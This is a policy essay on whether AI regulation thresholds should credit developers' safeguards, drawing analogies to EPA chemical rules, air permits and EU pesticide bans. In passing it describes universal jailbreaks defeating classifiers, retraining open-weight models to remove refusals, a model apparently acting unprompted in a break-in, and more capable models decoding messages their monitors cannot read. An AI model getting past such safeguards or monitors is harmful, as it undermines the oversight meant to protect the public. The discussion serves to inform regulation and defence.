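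Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), EPA can use its main power to restrict an existing chemical only if it finds an "unreasonable risk" under the chemical's conditions of use. If EPA counts respirators and gloves at this step, it may find that some uses fall below the threshold and leave them unregulated under that power.

A respirator's assigned protection factor shows how much it should reduce what a worker breathes in. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 20 parts per million (ppm) of a solvent, and the limit is 2 ppm averaged over a shift. A respirator with a factor of 10 brings the worker's exposure down to exactly 2 ppm. If the worker leaves it off for a tenth of the shift, the average nearly doubles:

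(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 20) = 3.8 ppm

A respirator with a protection factor of 50 would still leave average exposure at about 2.4 ppm, because most of the exposure would come from the time when the worker isn't wearing it. Assuming that workers always wear their equipment can therefore matter more than the equipment's quality.

After Congress overhauled the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, EPA estimated workers' exposure with and without protective equipment for the first ten chemicals it evaluated. *EPN Comments on TSCA Chemical Evaluation* (2025), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, lists protection factors of 10 and 50 for inhalation. But when EPA decided whether a risk was unreasonable, it assumed workers always had suitable equipment and used it properly. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* notes that EPA based its assumptions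 about workplace controls on professional judgement and reasonably available information.

Even under this assumption, EPA concluded in 2020 that 47 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers, posed an unreasonable risk, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*.

According to AIHA's *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA's Risk Evaluation Process* (2024), EPA stopped assuming in 2021 that workers wear protective equipment. It wrote the change into its procedures in 2024. In 2022 it revised its finding on methylene chloride without crediting protective equipment, and in 2024 it banned most uses of the solvent.

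In its 2024 rule, *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, EPA argued that assuming workers use protective equipment could lead it to underestimate their risk. Equipment may fit badly, malfunction or be unsuited to the chemical, and some employers break OSHA's workplace rules. Those rules also don't cover some people, including the self-employed, and many of OSHA's exposure limits for specific chemicals date from the 1970s.

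Critics replied that EPA would overestimate exposure and write needlessly strict rules. They also objected that EPA had no support for assuming that workers disregard requirements to wear protective equipment. EPA denied making that assumption. It said it would still expect to count equipment if it had information that "substantiates use, fit, and effectiveness", such as when a task is impossible without the equipment.

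After the change of administration, EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (September 2025) proposed revising the procedures again. The proposal would again let the agency assume in most circumstances that workers use compliant equipment, according to Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026*. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2025), which represents small businesses within the federal government, said the 2024 rule had placed unnecessary burdens on them.

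The Environmental Protection Network objected that the proposal would drop the requirement to include a scenario without protective equipment. In the first ten evaluations, readers could compare results with and without equipment and see how much a finding of safety depended on it. A similar argument supports publishing an AI model's test results with and without safeguards. UCSF PRHE (2025), a research programme on health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, went further and asked EPA to prohibit any consideration of protective equipment.

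Before EPA had finished its revision, a federal appeals court threw out both the 2022 finding on methylene chloride and the 2024 restrictions, for several reasons. The Fifth Circuit issued the ruling, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, on 15 September 2026. The court said EPA had to consider the use of protective equipment because it was "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of using the solvent, as quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*.

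The court also rejected EPA's concern about employers who don't comply. National Law Review's *What’s Next for the Future of TSCA* reports that the judges found no support for it in the data EPA cited and did not think gaps in OSHA's coverage justified disregarding EPA's earlier findings about workplace practices. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*, Judge Edith Jones wrote that the agency had "ignored widespread PPE [personal protective equipment] use".

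The holding is narrower than some of that language. According to the National Law Review, EPA must count protective equipment when substantial evidence in the record shows that workers use it. The 2024 procedures also allowed EPA to count equipment on good evidence, so the disagreement is partly about how much evidence is enough. The judges gave weight to OSHA's requirements and to evidence that commenters submitted, while EPA also wanted information on fit and effectiveness. The equivalent dispute for an AI safeguard would be whether a law requiring a filter is good evidence that the filter works.

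The decision binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), though it may influence similar cases elsewhere. EPA sent its revised procedures to the White House budget office for review on 4 November, and Legal 500 reported that the review was still pending on 23 November.

In the meantime, EPA has been collecting better evidence on protective equipment. When it published draft evaluations of two solvents in August and September 2026, it asked whether and how workers use such equipment, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*. The answers could change what EPA regulates. JD Supra's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* reports that EPA found 11 uses of that chemical needed regulation to protect workers. EPA did not credit protective equipment in those findings,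 although it acknowledged that equipment can reduce the risk.

### Which AI safeguards could meet these conditions

The regimes that credit safeguards differ in the proof they require, and the US air-pollution rules come closest to a full set of conditions.

| Decision | What makes the safeguard binding | How others can verify it | Whether it must already be in use | What happens if it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
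| Air pollution: whether a plant is major | An enforceable permit limit | Operating limits, monitoring and records | No, if the permit requires it once the plant runs | Penalties, and a full permit review if relaxing the limit makes the plant major |
| Habitats Directive: full assessment | The terms of the approval | Scientific evidence | No, but its benefits must be sufficiently certain | Depends on national enforcement |
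| EU impact assessment: screening | Depends on national law | The authority records the proposed measures | No | Depends on national law |
| US finding of no significant impact, under the 2011 guidance | Commitments the agency has authority to carry out | Monitoring | No | Possible further review |
| TSCA after *East Fork* | Usually OSHA's rules | Evidence in EPA's record | Yes, as a workplace practice | Usually OSHA enforcement |

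AI developers now have some binding duties, mostly to follow plans they wrote themselves. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission can go further by making a developer's specific commitments binding.

The closest AI equivalent to a synthetic-minor permit may have been Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June 2026, which exempted listed organisations from the export controls on Claude Mythos 5. The government could enforce this limit on access, but it lifted the controls four days later.

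The *Louisiana-Pacific* ruling suggests how to write a more durable limit. A promise to keep catastrophic risk low is like a bare cap on emissions, because an inspector cannot observe the risk directly. A limit could instead require a developer to run a particular classifier on all traffic, keep records for 30 days and send blocked requests to a weaker model, all of which an inspector could check. Anthropic already does most of this for Claude Fable 5, although it may handle blocked requests differently on some interfaces.

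Those checks would show that the classifier is running, but not that it stops a skilled attacker. An engineer can measure how much dust a filter catches and expect a similar result next month if the filter is maintained, but attackers look for a classifier's weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute found one in Fable 5's safeguards within hours. A regulator could require repeated outside attacks and set a minimum result, but nobody has agreed on what it should be.

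Access limits are easier to verify. If a developer offers a model only to listed organisations, an auditor can compare the list with the developer's account records. This works less well when one approved organisation has thousands of staff, and it does nothing about stolen weights.

A safeguard also has to be running wherever the model is, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A classifier on the public product, like a respirator worn for only part of a shift, is weak evidence about total risk if the developer runs unfiltered copies elsewhere.

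Lapses in AI safeguards are also harder to put right. The cement plant can lose its filters for an hour and stay far below its annual limit. If a model gives someone a working weapon design during an hour without filters, restoring the filters doesn't retrieve the design. Fines and renewed coverage may deter the next failure, but they compensate for much less of the harm than when a plant emits extra dust.

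Durable data filtering needs the least enforcement because the developer can't switch it off, though a regulator would still have to test whether someone could restore the missing capability. It is one of the few safeguards that could qualify for open-weight models, since a regulator would have to enforce a classifier requirement against everyone who runs a copy.

The air-pollution approach only partly fits planned AI safeguards. Regulators can count the cement plant's filters before they exist because the plant emits nothing until it opens, and the permit is already in force by then. But a dangerous AI model can be stolen or misused inside the company as soon as it is trained, which may be months before the developer switches on the safeguards for its public release.

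## Which AI systems each rule would cover

Counting safeguards would exclude some capable models from coverage, and which ones would depend heavily on how developers release them. The owner of a cement plant can calculate whether filters bring the plant below the threshold for a major source of air pollution. A developer could do a similar calculation for an AI model and its safeguards, but with much less certain inputs.

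### A worked example

A simple version needs three quantities:

- *h* is the model's success rate on a test of dangerous tasks with its safeguards off.
- *e* is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards block when they are running.
- *r* is the share of use in which the safeguards remain in place.

The safeguards stop a share *e* × *r* of all harmful attempts, and the rest face the model's full ability:

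residual score = *h* × (1 − *e* × *r*)

Suppose a legislator sets the threshold at 0.10. A rule that leaves out safeguards compares *h* with that threshold, while a rule that counts them compares the residual score with it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| System | *h* | *e* | *r* | Residual score | Does the rule cover it if safeguards are left out? | Does the rule cover it if safeguards count? |
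|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with strong safeguards | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.041 | Yes | No |
| The same model with open weights and safeguards removed | 0.60 | n/a | 0 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model with weaker safeguards | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.168 | Yes | Yes |
| Weak model without safeguards | 0.08 | n/a | 0 | 0.08 | No | No |

The rules disagree only about the strongly protected hosted model. Its residual score is about half the weak model's, which may be a fair comparison while the safeguards are working. But if they fail, the hosted model's score rises to 0.60, whereas the weak model's score cannot rise above 0.08 unless somebody improves the model.

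Setting the residual score equal to 0.10 gives the break-even point:

*e* × *r* = 1 − 0.10/*h*

A model with *h* = 0.60 leaves coverage only if its safeguards stop more than 83.3% of attempts. The required share rises with *h*, from 50% at *h* = 0.20 to 90% at *h* = 1, so even a model that passes every dangerous test could leave coverage if its safeguards were effective enough.

GPT-6 Astra comes close to that extreme. It scored 100% on ExploitBench and refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks. With *r* at 1, those figures give a residual score of 0.085, before counting any protection from OpenAI's classifiers. The figures come from different tests, so 0.085 is not an estimate of Astra's danger. Still, a threshold that looks strict could exempt Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

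The result also depends on whose figures the regulator uses. The developer of the strongly protected hosted model claims that its safeguards stop 93.1% of attempts (0.95 × 0.98). If they actually stop 80%, about 13 percentage points fewer, the residual score is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, and the rule that counts safeguards should cover the model. The rule that leaves out safeguards would miss this model only if testers understated its success rate at least sixfold, from 0.60 to 0.10 or less. For a model with *h* near 0.10, though, a small testing error could change the result under that rule too.

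### What the score leaves out

The score is a rate per attempt, so it doesn't depend on how many attempts people make. At 0.041, ten attempts would produce 0.4 successes on average and a thousand would produce 41. A widely used product could therefore cause more harm than a rarely used one with a higher score.

The formula also leaves out severity, so it gives the same result whether the test involves stealing passwords or making a pathogen that could start a pandemic. A legislator could set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, with a lower one for pathogens, but would still have to decide how much lower.

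The formula also doesn't account for failures that affect all users at once. One filter might miss a random 5% of attempts. Another might block every attempt until someone publishes a universal jailbreak, then block none until the developer fixes it 5% of a year later. If attempts were spread evenly over the year, both filters would block 95% of them, but during the lapse every user of the product with the second filter would have access to a model that scores 0.60. Attackers would also rush to use the jailbreak while it worked, so more than 5% of the year's attempts would probably get through.

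### Coverage by type of release

The two rules would give different results mostly for hosted models. These run on computers that the developer or its partners control, so filters can stay in place for nearly all use. If someone steals the weights, though, the strongly protected model in the example has no more protection than the unprotected one.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. Most users won't bother, which creates a trap for whoever drafts the rule. Suppose 95% of use involves unaltered copies, and their refusals block 95% of harmful requests. The calculation is then:

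0.60 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.059

The rule stops covering the model even though a determined attacker can use an altered copy. To avoid this, the rule would have to use a value of *r* measured among people attempting harm instead of across all use. For open-weight models, it is safest to assume that *r* is 0. Durable data filtering would still help the developer because it lowers *h*.

A model used only inside the company may run without the filters built for customers. Its score is then 0.60, however well those filters work on the public version. A rule that takes effect only at public release would miss this model whether or not it counted safeguards. California and New York require large developers to report summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to LexBlog. Fewer people can misuse an internal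 model, so the bigger concern may be what the model does unprompted, as in the Hugging Face break-in. To cover that danger, *e* would have to measure how often monitoring stops the model in time.

Some developers sell one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Suppose the two hosted systems in the example are products built on one model, and 90% of use goes through the better-protected product. Their combined score is:

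0.9 × 0.041 + 0.1 × 0.168 = 0.054

The average is below the threshold, although the weaker product is well above it. A regulator could prevent this by scoring each product separately, or by scoring the model on its least protected version. Vetting customers also does not lower the score, because it reduces the number of harmful attempts and not the share that succeed. Mythos 5 would therefore look much less protected than it was.

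When another company alters a model, it can change *h* as well as the safeguards. If a company trained the weak model on specialised data and raised *h* from 0.08 to 0.15, both rules would cover the altered model, but only if someone tested it again. Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

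Retraining a model to remove its refusals goes beyond anything on that list. California's computing total includes fine-tuning and later modifications, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, so a company that retrains a model already above the computing threshold might count as a frontier developer itself. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce against anonymous users who share altered copies online.

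### What compute thresholds miss and sweep in

The first two systems in the example are the same trained model, so a threshold on training compute covers both or neither. A threshold on company size also leaves out safeguards, because effective filters don't reduce a developer's annual revenue. But neither threshold measures danger directly.

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Four models show how far the two can diverge:

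| Model | Access | Estimated training operations | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Hosted | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.3 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | Hosted | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |

The index measures general ability, which is only a rough guide to dangerous ability. If the two did match, a rule that left out safeguards would treat DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 alike. A rule that counted safeguards might cover V4 Pro but not GPT-5, because anyone can remove V4 Pro's refusals. A strict threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-5 and GPT-4o but not V4 Pro, even though GPT-4o scores about 20 points lower than V4 Pro.

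Outsiders can't be sure which side of the threshold these models are on. Epoch AI gives its V4 Pro estimate a margin of error of up to ten times in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^26. The margin for GPT-5 is thirtyfold. Developers have better records, but an authority would need access to them to check an undisclosed figure.

California and New York have no explicit equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold, as Sexton notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026).

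Training compute and capability can diverge partly because models can use more computing when they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a capability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons longer or tries many answers. Neither the EU threshold nor the one in Executive Order 14110 counts this later computing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably trained with more than 10^25 operations and o3-mini with fewer.

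Distillation can have a similar effect. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs inherits much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's original law covered some distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the computing behind the larger "teacher" model. It also recommends counting repeated work and abandoned branches of training, since developers could otherwise leave large parts of a project out of the total.

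Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a rule should treat a model that keeps learning after release. If all the computing used to run such a model counted as training, a popular but fairly weak one could eventually cross the threshold just by serving customers.

Compute thresholds also cover models that few people would consider especially dangerous today. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes the video generators Sora and Veo, as well as Inflection-2, a language model from 2023. The compute used to train a model never falls, so these models stay above a fixed threshold even after newer models far surpass them.

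Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after the veto of SB 1047, makes a good case for keeping the compute threshold anyway. It proposes testing every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities and restricting models based only on the results. Without such a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Alternative measures, such as the number of users, are usually available only after release. The proposal works best if the threshold is low enough to include models like V4 Pro, though that means testing more harmless ones.

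### How many models and developers are above the lines

No official count is available, so the best figures come from Epoch AI. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. Its later capability data adds GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for a total of at least 36 models from 13 developers. Epoch estimates that three models exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It considers the Grok 4 and Opus 4 figures speculative.

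The real totals are almost certainly higher. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models reach the lower threshold, and its capability data has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run, probably more because developers disclose so little than because their newer models are smaller.

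Forecasts suggest that the number of models above each threshold will rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. It counts each main training run once, however many products a developer builds on it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow from the European threshold of 10^25 to the American threshold of 10^26 in less than a year and a half.

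Governments may eventually have better counts of the models and developers covered. Article 52 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements. Governments could use these filings to count developers, whose number should change more slowly than the number of models.

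### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the developer. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Whether the rule covered a company would not depend on its filters, or on whether it sold its best model or kept it for internal use.

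Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument against danger-based thresholds applies to both rules in the worked example. If a high score on a dangerous-task test brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to disclose what they find. The public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help governments find out which properties are dangerous, so they think it unwise to make coverage depend on knowing this already.

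They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might have a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model with it. Each could score below 0.10 alone, but someone using both might do much better. A spy might steal a training method instead of a model, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A rule that covers the whole company can address all of these. It also avoids disputes about when an update becomes a new model, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is building.

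Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation, in which a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison fits hosted AI models well, since their safety depends on filters and monitoring that the developer has to keep running. Developers can't control copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the comparison fits those models less well.

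Size thresholds can also reflect political bargaining. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Brookings reports that critics worry companies will restructure to stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle such evasion with the common-control tests used in banking law, which treat related companies as one. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

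A company threshold doesn't determine which of the company's models need strong safeguards. A regulator would need something like *h*, tested with safeguards off, for that. It could combine the two, using company size to determine who must run the tests and the results to determine what each model requires. This would also weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because a covered developer would have to test regardless of the results it expected. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss another combination, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the rules.

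Their proposal is weakest if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. A small company spending far less than $1 billion could then release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. They suggest that strict controls on possessing powerful models might become necessary, but they worry that these would restrict personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

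## Arguments for leaving safeguards out and for counting them

Legislators can use company size to determine who has to test a model, but they still have to decide whether good safeguards should exempt a developer from any requirements. Almost everyone in this debate wants developers to have safeguards, but they disagree about when a regulator should start taking them into account. Some objections to hazard thresholds are really about the release standard.

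### Exemption in return for a promise

Legislators usually write a threshold to make developers protect dangerous models. If a developer can stay outside the threshold by promising protections, the law no longer requires that developer to provide them. The European Commission uses similar reasoning when it refuses to let mitigations take a model out of its systemic-risk class. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 plan for federal legislation, the advocacy group ARI makes the related complaint that developers can now revise their safety commitments "at will". A developer could therefore gain an exemption by making a promise one year and drop the promise the next.

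The best reply is to make the exemption last only as long as the safeguard does, as American air-pollution law does for plants with enforceable limits. That would deal with a developer who promises a filter and never builds it. But someone would have to check the filter, which would require the developer to keep records and report failures. The developer would then already have many of the duties that coverage would have imposed. The objection therefore rules out exemptions based on promises alone, but it is a weak reason to reject lighter duties that come with inspections.

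### Safeguards that nobody can test yet

Testers cannot attack a filter that a developer has not built. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise AI companies for assuming that they can produce working safeguards for complex systems within months or years. They wrote the paper in April 2025 for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster, but the views are their own.

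A developer could answer that it plans to reuse a safeguard it has already tested, as Anthropic did when it carried Fable 5's biology protections over to Fable 5.1. That is better evidence than an untested design, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives reasons for caution. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A more capable model can also be easier to attack, for instance when it can decode messages that an older monitoring model cannot. Testers would therefore have to attack the inherited safeguard again on the new model.

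This argument applies almost fully to any coverage decision made before or during training, but it is much weaker at release, because the safeguard should exist by then.

### Safeguards that fail or disappear

Even a safeguard that passes its tests may not last. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that someone who steals a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with further training. A developer might also deliberately weaken its own safeguards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points to a clause in an older version of Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without them. OpenAI's current framework has a similar clause. Bowen and colleagues argue that regulators need results from tests without safeguards to prepare for the worst case, even if an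 attacker is extremely unlikely to get past the safeguards.

Recent tests support part of this argument. When AISI's testers used a universal jailbreak to get past a system's safeguards, the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The increase AISI measured in the expert effort needed to get past safeguards, from minutes to hours, was mostly for biological misuse, and at companies that had worked hard on their defences.

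The differences between companies remained large in 2026. In July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. Two models withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, while the safeguards of the other two could be defeated at little cost.

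Collman and colleagues wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to collapse within minutes or days of a model's release, and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. This claim now looks too sweeping for the best-defended models, although government testers still made progress against Fable 5 within hours. It remains fair for many other models, and a regulator cannot tell whether a model is well defended just by knowing that its developer has installed a filter.

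AISI also makes the best case for imperfect safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to find, which gives defenders time to prepare. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), AI policy researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, warn in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that mitigations are often too weak to be the only line of defence. Both can be right, because a filter that will eventually fail is still worth requiring. But its value doesn't show that developers who have one should be exempt from the rules.

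The argument that safeguards can fail is strongest for open-weight models and stolen weights, because the developer no longer controls the model. For a well-tested hosted model, the argument supports making any credit for safeguards expire unless testers renew it, but not refusing credit altogether.

### Who supplies the estimates

Developers know their own models better than regulators do, and they earn more if the official estimate of danger is low. People who favour risk estimates accept this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the fullest case for limits on risk, but they warn that such limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Collman and colleagues are harsher, and think an honest account of the risk would scare off investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist.

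Small amounts of optimism are hard to spot because they multiply. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk of a biological attack into five steps: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If one assessor shades the estimate for each step down by a fifth, the combined estimate becomes:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The total is then two thirds too low, although each figure looks reasonable on its own. Koessler and colleagues would give each step to a different assessor. That should help, since strangers are less likely to err in the same direction, but it would help less if the developer chose and paid all of them.

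One good reply is that developers can also bias capability tests, simply by not trying very hard to get the model to succeed. Another is that governments hold some of the relevant information, including intelligence that companies lack about attackers and weak points in society. A regulator with that intelligence could make its own estimate or challenge the developer's.

Even allowing for these replies, a capability test is easier to check than a forecast of how many people will attempt an attack, because an outside team can repeat the test but nobody can rerun the forecast. Newman and colleagues conclude that independent bodies should help set the thresholds as well as check them, because regulators of food and medicines don't let manufacturers be the only judges of safety.

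### Harm matters more than ability

Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "more principled" than capability thresholds, reasoning that a dangerous ability causes no harm if nobody can use it. A risk threshold limits harm directly, and it can measure the danger from cyber attacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Separate capability thresholds may allow far more danger in one field than in another without anyone noticing.

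They add that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and pay too little attention to how likely that is. This can make a capability threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the example that instructions alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because someone would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials. In cybersecurity, Help Net Security notes that AISI's Zero Energy network differed from a real company's. It was small and had no real users or cloud identity services, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation.

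These are good reasons to consider likelihood when choosing a capability threshold, but none of them concerns the developer's own filters. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model's help leads to a mass-casualty attack, and intelligence agencies expect 20 serious attempts a year. If all 20 attackers use the model with no safeguards, the highest acceptable chance of success per attempt is roughly:

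0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

The capability threshold should be set at the level of ability where experts think an attacker's chance of success passes 1 in 200,000. If testers later show that a filter stops 90% of such attackers, the threshold stays the same, but the developer could release a model that would give an attacker a 1 in 20,000 chance without the filter.

The example also shows why the method deserves only limited trust. No expert can reliably tell a 1 in 200,000 chance from a 1 in 20,000 chance for an attack that has never happened. People also disagree about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

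The choice of baseline also causes problems. Ziosi and colleagues note that many companies measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some existing level of danger, but use different baselines. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Collman and colleagues make a similar criticism of company frameworks. They reviewed five, including the 2023 version of OpenAI's, and found that none stated a numerical limit on the risk that could remain after mitigation or a process for estimating it. They want companies to publish their estimate of total risk, the reliability of their mitigations, the residual risk they will accept, and how they got each number. A rough guess would do at first, since the company could improve it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that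 some developers and researchers have begun working out how to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests.

This criticism concerns the decision to proceed, and it is compatible with leaving safeguards out of a threshold. Collman and colleagues don't propose exempting anyone from a rule. They doubt that engineers could build adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, and they think a company should stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. A developer could give the explicit estimate of residual risk they demand and still be covered by a rule because of what its model can do.

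So the argument from harm correctly explains what thresholds are for, and it should influence where legislators set them. But it doesn't show that a developer's own safeguards should determine who is covered.

### The burden on careful developers

If a threshold leaves out safeguards, a company that spends heavily on protection has the same duties as a careless one with an equally capable model. This conflicts with the principle, set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), that duties should be proportionate to risk so that companies can afford them and keep innovating. Google DeepMind's researchers note that safeguards can block beneficial uses and slow development. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on risk lets companies look for cheaper and better ways to meet it, whereas a fixed list of measures may commit everyone to methods that soon become outdated.

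The usual reply is that a careful company is rewarded at release, when it is allowed to sell its model and a careless company is not. That is true only if the law sets a standard for release. California's SB 53 sets none, so a developer with good filters gets no permission that a rival with poor filters lacks. Under SB 53, the objection that careful companies go unrewarded is therefore largely right, although companies also protect their models to avoid lawsuits and keep customers. Legislators could address the objection by adding a release standard or by reducing some duties for well-protected models. Exempting those models from the law would go much further than is needed to answer the objection.

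### The EU's pesticide bans

European pesticide law is a useful test of the charge that hazard rules over-regulate, because it goes further than any of the AI laws discussed so far. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), the EU generally refuses to approve an active substance (the ingredient that kills the pest) if it has certain dangerous properties, such as causing some kinds of cancer or genetic damage, disrupting hormones, or persisting and building up in living things. Protective clothing and careful spraying don't normally change that decision. For several of these properties, the regulation makes an exception where human exposure would be negligible, for example because farmers use the product in a closed system.

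Manufacturers and farming groups predicted that these "cut-off criteria" would remove products that farmers could use safely and leave them fewer ways to control resistant pests. The European Commission (2016) examined the same concerns when choosing criteria for hormone disruptors. It counted the products and crops that each option could affect, but cautioned that its screening did not evaluate individual substances or prejudge any decision. The totals therefore could not show how many products would be withdrawn.

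The complaint has continued, and the Commission wrote that farmers "face a shrinking toolbox" when it asked for comments on plans to simplify food law. PAN Europe, a network of groups that campaign against pesticides, replied that 422 active substances were still approved and that the law was meant to keep inherently toxic ones off the market. The Commission had said in its 2020 evaluation that the aim was to reduce dependence on pesticides, not to eliminate them.

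The counts give both sides something. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2020), the EU had set residue limits for 486 approved substances by the end of 2018. If the two figures are roughly comparable, the total has fallen by about 13%:

(486 − 422) ÷ 486 ≈ 0.13

That is a real loss of choice, though hardly a collapse. The total could also understate the loss of older chemicals, because regulators approved new substances over the same years. It also doesn't show why substances left. Some fail an ordinary risk assessment, and manufacturers stop defending others that no longer earn enough.

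Regulators have also applied the hazard rules slowly. The EU labels approved substances "candidates for substitution" if they have worrying properties and authorities should look for safer alternatives. *The slow decrease of active substance candidates for substitution* (2021) notes that the first candidates appeared only in 2015, four years after the regulation took effect. In March 2026, PAN Europe (2026) was still objecting to plans to extend the approval of benzovindiflupyr, a fungicide that meets two of the three criteria for persistence, accumulation and toxicity.

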